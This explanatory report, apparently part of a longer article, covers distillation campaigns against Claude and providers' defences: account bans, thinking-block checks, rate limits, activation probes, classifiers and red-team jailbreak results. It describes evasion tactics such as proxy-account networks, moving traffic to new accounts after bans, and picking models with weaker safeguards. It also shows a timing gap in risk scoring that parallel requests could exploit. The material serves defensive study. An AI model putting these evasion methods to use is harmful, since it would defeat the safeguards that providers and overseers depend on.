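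Other American companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025, and in 2026 Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how many requests each account sent in four of the campaigns against Claude. The estimate for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, assumes that all the requests went through the 273 accounts Anthropic mentions.

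| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Even on the busiest day of the largest campaign, the average account sent only one request every 100 seconds.

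The September cases show that some campaigns lack the first two signals. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, without telling the customers, and saved the answers for training. Those customers asked about many different things, so the prompts had no common structure or narrow focus. To detect this traffic, a provider would have to rely mainly on what the accounts had in common. Alibaba, by contrast, added the same instruction to each request, which a provider can match easily.

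Some distillation produces no suspicious traffic. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through intermediary apps and routing services. The original requests may have come from ordinary users with no connection to a laboratory. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect such conversations.

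Bans alone were not enough either, because when Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in the second group had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to a particular organisation and act against all of them together. This is harder when laboratories share a network, because Anthropic cannot tell which laboratory sent a given request just from knowing that the account belongs to the network.

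### What the US government recommends

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned about large-scale distillation. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun. Anthropic's list also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name.

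The agencies' first recommendation is to look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developer teams, so they advise providers to compare each subscription with its usage. Other warning signs, as CyberInsider reports, are new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, round-the-clock automated activity, one account used from several network addresses, and coordinated behaviour across different routes into the service.

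The second recommendation is that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, to make those responses less useful for training. This has the same drawback as the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, because a wrongly suspected customer would not know about it. The agencies also describe laboratories that test the quality of responses for signs of alteration, so the method could fail against a careful laboratory and still mislead an honest developer who runs no such tests.

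The third is to share information between model providers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests to them. In one campaign, according to Anthropic, Zhipu sent cybersecurity challenges to another American laboratory's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, so each provider saw only part of the operation. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, but switched to those two models because its employees thought they had weaker safeguards. One company's defences can therefore push a campaign towards another company.

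Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and in February some of these partners corroborated its findings with observations from their own services. Companies can share a network address or payment detail without revealing anyone's prompts. But an honest customer who used the same address as a distiller could then lose access to several providers at once.

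### The defences announced in October

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic estimates that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, which it describes as early evidence.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) summarises Anthropic's detection measures. A two-stage classifier screens for requests that try to obtain Claude's protected reasoning. Accounts that keep sending such requests face stricter usage limits and may lose access. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

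Two hours is fast, but at Alibaba's peak rate a campaign would collect about 250,000 responses in that time, or roughly 70 per account. A single account using the Start tier's full request allowance could send 480,000 requests in the same period, so fast bans work best alongside low limits for new accounts.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifiers. If that rate applies to requests, a developer who sends a million could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. Customers whose work resembles distillation would probably be wrongly blocked more often than others. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, including those it classifies as distillation.

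### What the API changes require of developers

Other defences make Claude's reasoning harder to obtain for every user. Claude reasons before it answers, and the API returns that reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The developer's software cannot read the block but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Users can get a summary of the reasoning, which is less useful than the original for training another model.

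According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now also checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Anthropic introduced the check because distillers often edit earlier parts of a conversation to extract the reasoning.

On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it finds the most distillation-related abuse among them. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to everyone.

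Honest developers edit earlier messages too. A long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert a reminder into its instructions or change its tools partway through a task. Software that does this may now need changes. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits, including a service that summarises older messages while leaving recent ones intact, but some are still in beta.

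A developer who is not ready to make the changes can tell the API to discard the affected thinking blocks. The request then succeeds, but Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. This can greatly increase output tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a temporary measure.

Several newer models also restrict the use of a block to the account that created it and linked accounts in the same organisation, so a laboratory cannot easily move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. The API can also discard a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing. In either case, the request goes through without the rejected block's reasoning, so a mistake somewhat reduces quality and speed for an honest customer but does not interrupt the work.

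### Better detection or less to steal?

The estimated fall of 90 to 99% combines the effects of catching distillers and of hiding the reasoning they want. It refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", in words quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That number depends on two things:

reasoning harvested = requests answered × average reasoning obtained per request.

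If detection stops 95% of distillers' requests and each remaining request yields half as much reasoning as before, the total reasoning they collect falls to 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5% of its former level. The total would be the same if detection stopped only half of the requests and each of the others yielded 5% as much reasoning, but the distillers would still get half as many final answers as before.

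Those answers can be valuable without the reasoning. DeepSeek and Zhipu used Claude to grade other models' responses, and Xiaomi used it to turn its customers' coding sessions into training material. Hiding Claude's reasoning would do little to prevent either use. Unlike detection, however, it works against distillers the provider has never noticed.

Anthropic could separate the two effects by publishing the number of requests from known campaigns before and after each change. The 31 August cut-off also allows a comparison between accounts opened just before and just after it, because on Fable 5.1 the new check covers only the later ones. This comparison would be imperfect, since distillers have a reason to prefer older accounts.

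Another weakness of the estimate is that Anthropic can count only the reasoning taken by distillers it has identified, so a campaign that got better at hiding would look like a successful defence. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections and does not know how long the improvement will last.

### How much outsiders can check

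Neither the February nor the September disclosure includes a response from the laboratories that Anthropic accuses. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate method. The ministry's second argument does not address their objection, which is to distillation without permission through fraudulent accounts.

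Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these laboratories and supports US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Its February disclosure presents the campaigns as a reason to keep those restrictions. Anthropic has described the evidence for its attributions but has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check whether metadata correctly identified a particular researcher or how many honest customers showed the same signals.

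The agencies' warning gives the accusations some support, but it is not fully independent because it repeats some of the same incidents, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Some of its dates are also wrong or poorly explained. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

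Even if the request counts are all accurate, they are a poor measure of what the laboratories gained. Zhipu sent over 3 million requests in ten days, but used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. The counts also do not show how much the resulting models improved, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the central question. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation produces significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That finding makes a large effect plausible, but does not measure the effect on any of the accused companies' models.

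### The customer who said it was only testing

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude. The user said that Anthropic had accused the company of collecting responses to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said the company trained no models, and suspected that the accusation was prompted by its regression tests, which were automated prompts that ran whenever the company changed its AI settings.

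Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* that nothing in the story has been confirmed. The user did not publish Anthropic's message or post again in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. Another user in the same discussion reported that a classifier had flagged an AI agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was working on tax forms.

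The explanation is plausible because regression tests produce several of the signals described above. A company running them sends many similar prompts on a narrow range of subjects in automated batches and saves the responses. But a provider could check how many prompts are exact copies of earlier ones. Regression tests usually reuse the same prompts, whereas a distiller gains more from new ones because repeated questions add little to a training set.

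Several people in the discussion suggested instead that somebody had stolen the company's API key. Anthropic's September report describes a market in stolen keys, many of which customers had accidentally exposed in public code or apps. A thief's requests look to the provider like the customer's own, and Anthropic's commercial terms hold customers responsible for all activity on their accounts. If the key was stolen, the company could honestly deny distilling Claude even though someone else had used its account to do so.

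Cornelißen advises companies to use separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks, and to keep their own records of what each key is for. Those records would help a falsely accused customer respond within a day, and Anthropic could compare them with its logs to see whether the suspicious requests came from the test system or from somewhere the customer did not recognise.

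## Which checks can run before inference

Accounts, networks and timing provided much of the evidence against the distillation campaigns. A provider has this information before inference, so checks that use it can run at the edge. A request rejected there uses no model time, and a limit on one account leaves capacity for the others. The edge servers already handle the account's key and network address, so checking them requires no new data.

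The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that ranks software security risks, warns in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* that uncontrolled use of a language model can lead to outages, financial losses and theft of the model's abilities. In a "denial of wallet" attack, for example, somebody exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up a bill the victim cannot afford. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model. With a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute, a thief with a stolen key could add $16 a minute to the owner's bill, but a $500 monthly cap would stop this after about half an hour.

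Unbounded consumption rose from tenth on OWASP's 2025 list to sixth on the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. The 2025 entry recommends rate limits, user quotas and limits on input size, all of which can run at the edge. The entry groups model copying with flooding a service, but these limits do little against distillation campaigns that spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

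### Signals before, during and after inference

| When the provider has it | Signals | Decisions they support |
|---|---|---|
| Before inference | Request and token counts, prompt length, similarity to earlier prompts, the account's past record | Reject traffic over a limit, turn away a suspended account, apply stricter settings to a risky one |
| During inference | The model's activations | Stop a response before or while the model writes it |
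| After inference | Refusals, output text | Count refusals, find memorised passages, warn or ban the account |

The boundary between the last two groups is not sharp, because some output checks run while the model is still writing.

Checks at the edge are enough to enforce limits on how much an account sends and to block accounts the provider has already suspended. They cannot determine whether a new prompt from an account with a clean record will produce a harmful response. Refusal tests and output matching can run only after the model has produced some output.

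It is harder to decide whether similarity checks should run before inference. Hash lookups are fast enough for the edge, but legitimate prompts that share a template also match, so a match should lead to a closer check rather than a rejection. The clustering monitor described earlier noticeably delays only about 1% of requests, but it runs a language model on all of them.

### The cost of checking a long prompt

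A provider can also have a small classifier judge the prompt's content before the main model starts, but longer prompts take more compute to classify.

At Fable 5.2's price, a 100,000-token prompt costs $0.80 before the model writes anything. Cunningham and colleagues built their second-stage classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens in 2025, so a similar classifier would cost about $0.10 to run on the same prompt. A counter lookup would cost about $0.00000003 if a server costs $1 an hour and handles 10,000 lookups per second.

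A linear probe on the model's activations falls between the two. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion. Multiplying the classifier's price by that ratio gives a rough estimate of the probe's cost.

| Check | Cost for the prompt | Share of the model's $0.80 |
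|---|---|---|
| Counter lookup | $0.00000003 | 0.000003% |
| Linear probe | $0.000005 | 0.0006% |
| Small classifier | $0.10 | 12.5% |

The counter pays for itself if it rejects one such prompt in 29 million, while the classifier has to reject one in eight. A classifier that blocked 0.05% of prompts would save an average of $0.0004 per prompt and cost 250 times as much. Saving model time is therefore a good reason to run a counter early, but a provider has to justify an early classifier by the harm it prevents.

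Caching makes the classifier even more expensive relative to the model. When an agent resends a history that Fable 5.2 has already processed, reading 100,000 tokens from the model's cache costs $0.02. A classifier that processed the same tokens from scratch would cost five times as much. At Haiku 4.5's cache price, the classifier would still cost half of that $0.02.

### Cheap checks inside the model

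A probe uses the model's activations, so it can run only after the model has started processing the prompt, and it can't save the compute spent on that step. It can still block a request before the user receives any output, because the model processes the whole prompt before it generates a response.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by asking human red-teamers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions.

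| Design | Extra compute, relative to the oldest design | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and output together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

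Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for its original classifiers. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combines their scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The reduction in refusals was smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% reported earlier suggests. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study, but the version of the oldest design used in this comparison refused only 0.073% of requests, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. The two intermediate designs, which had no probe, refused fewer requests than the final one, so the probe's main benefit was that it needed little compute.

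The final system may also be harder to jailbreak, but red-teamers found too few jailbreaks to be sure. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk jailbreak, and none of their methods worked on all eight questions. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The automated search by Davies and colleagues, which defeated Constitutional Classifiers, used more than three times as many requests as the red-teamers did.

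In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google trained probes to detect cybersecurity misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each prompt.

| Errors | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
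| Very long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by a red-teaming model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful request hidden in a large codebase has almost no effect on the result. Long prompts weaken text classifiers in the same way. The chosen probe instead scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score.

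Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepting the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sending the other 8% of cases to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

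These findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, and suggest using the techniques alongside measures aimed at users.

The most recent of these studies, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), measured delay as well as compute. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a model from the American company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries information from earlier tokens forward as it scores each new one. In a test on long agent sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. Both had thresholds intended to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions.

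The probe needs little arithmetic, but with 64 simultaneous users it reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four graphics processors. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds because the system held each token until its score arrived. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alarms came before the answer began. At least one successful attack still went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, and the attacker had not adapted to the probe. The probe also flagged 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. That rate would produce 5,600 false alarms per million sessions, too many if each alarm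 ended the session.

### Passing a risk score to the next request

A refusal comes too late to affect the request that caused it, but the provider can use it to screen the account's next request. The later stages can write a risk score to the account's record, and the edge can read that score in the same lookup that checks the rate limit. OpenAI's running tally of risk levels, described earlier, is one version of this design.

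In this invented example, each refusal adds 0.4 to an account's score, and the edge rejects requests once the score reaches 0.8. Writing a response and updating the record takes 10 seconds.

| Request | Arrives at | Score at the edge | Decision | Result | Updated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 | Admit | Refused | 0.4 at 10 s |
| 2 | 3 s | 0 | Admit | Refused | 0.8 at 13 s |
| 3 | 6 s | 0 | Admit | Answered | 0.8 at 16 s |
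| 4 | 12 s | 0.4 | Admit | Refused | 1.2 at 22 s |
| 5 | 25 s | 1.2 | Reject | Never reaches the model | 1.2 |

The first two refusals are enough to block the account, but the score only reaches 0.8 at 13 seconds, one second after request 4 arrives. By then the model has started on request 3, which it answers. Rejecting request 5 achieves nothing if that answer was all the user wanted.

A program that sends requests in parallel can exploit the delay much more. With a limit of 4,000 requests per minute and a bucket that holds a full minute's allowance, an account could send up to 4,667 requests in the first 10 seconds, before any score takes effect. Capping the number of requests still awaiting a score addresses this more directly than lowering the rate limit. If a new account can have only five such requests at once, at most four others can be in progress when a score crosses the threshold.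 OWASP recommends limiting queued actions to protect capacity, and the same control would work here. An established customer with a large batch job would need a much higher cap.

The edge can pass a risky account's score to the probe instead of rejecting the account outright. The probe then sends more of the account's requests to the compute-intensive classifier. The additional checks apply mainly to accounts that have given some reason for suspicion, and a mistaken score briefly delays an honest customer's requests instead of making them fail. The score should decline over time, because a few refusals in March are weak evidence about an account in November.

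### Counters in several regions

A large service runs in several regions, and an account can send requests to all of them. If every region checks one central counter, the limit is exact, but requests in regions far from the counter must wait for its reply. A wait of 100 milliseconds would be about as long as the delay Alfano and colleagues measured when their probe shared the model's processors.

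Separate counters avoid the wait but make the limit less accurate. With three regions and a full bucket of 50 credits, an account could spend all 50 in each region and send 150 requests at once. Giving each region a third of the allowance would prevent this, but a customer who uses only one region would then get a third of what it paid for.

The regions can instead keep local counts and exchange them every few seconds. The account can exceed its limit between exchanges, but if the provider lets the balance go negative, the account has to wait for the balance to recover, so the long-run limit still holds. This is accurate enough for managing capacity. Suspensions need to spread faster, because an attacker suspended in one region can move to another that has not yet received the update.

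### When the limiter fails

If the edge cannot reach the counters, the provider must choose between admitting requests unchecked (failing open) and rejecting them (failing closed). *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software for running activation probes that offers the same choice. Operators can set a timeout for each probe and decide what happens when it expires. The software also has a circuit breaker, which temporarily stops calls to a failing component so that requests do not keep waiting for it.

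Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. Suppose a rate limiter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. Failing closed would cut off every customer for that time, while failing open would give a campaign that needs weeks less than an hour of unlimited access. Failing open is therefore usually better for a rate limiter, with a rough local limit as a backup in case an attacker caused the failure by flooding the service. This fits OWASP's advice to keep part of a service running under heavy load instead of letting it fail completely.

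A classifier that guards against help with biological weapons should fail closed, at least for requests that a simpler check flags as suspicious, because a few answers could do serious harm. The edge can fall back on the last copy of the account's record it received. That copy may lack the newest refusals, but it will still identify most of the accounts already suspended by the provider.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

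Customers can also reach Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The cloud company may then control the network edge and hold the payment details and network addresses, while the model's developer may receive only a customer identifier. A reseller adds another layer between the developer and the customer.

This weakens the argument for deciding everything at the edge, because no single edge has all the evidence. It also complicates the risk score, because an account with a high score on one route can start again at zero on another if the developer and the cloud company do not share a stable identifier for the customer. They could share the identifier and score without sharing prompts, but they would have to agree on what the score means and who handles appeals.

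Activation probes depend less on the route a request takes, because they can run wherever the model does. They can detect a harmful request even if the developer knows nothing about its sender, but in that case the developer has no account to penalise.

### Who pays for a wrongly blocked request

When the edge rejects a request, the model has processed no tokens, so there is no model use to charge for. A block during inference may come after the model has already read a 100,000-token prompt at a price of $0.80. The provider must then either bear the cost or charge the customer, who may be honest and blocked by mistake.

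Not charging for blocked prompts would lose a provider little revenue on ordinary traffic. If it blocked 0.05% of those prompts, it would lose 0.05% of the revenue from them. But an attacker whose search triggers a block on half its requests would get those attempts free. Anthropic's policy of charging for blocked prompts only in categories with few measured false positives limits both problems. A provider could also waive the charge for accounts with an occasional block and keep it for accounts with hundreds.

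Another way to limit the harm of a mistake is to answer with a weaker model. Anthropic sends many of the biology and cybersecurity requests flagged on Fable 5.2 to older Opus models. API customers have to configure this themselves, so developers who have not done so may still have their requests blocked.
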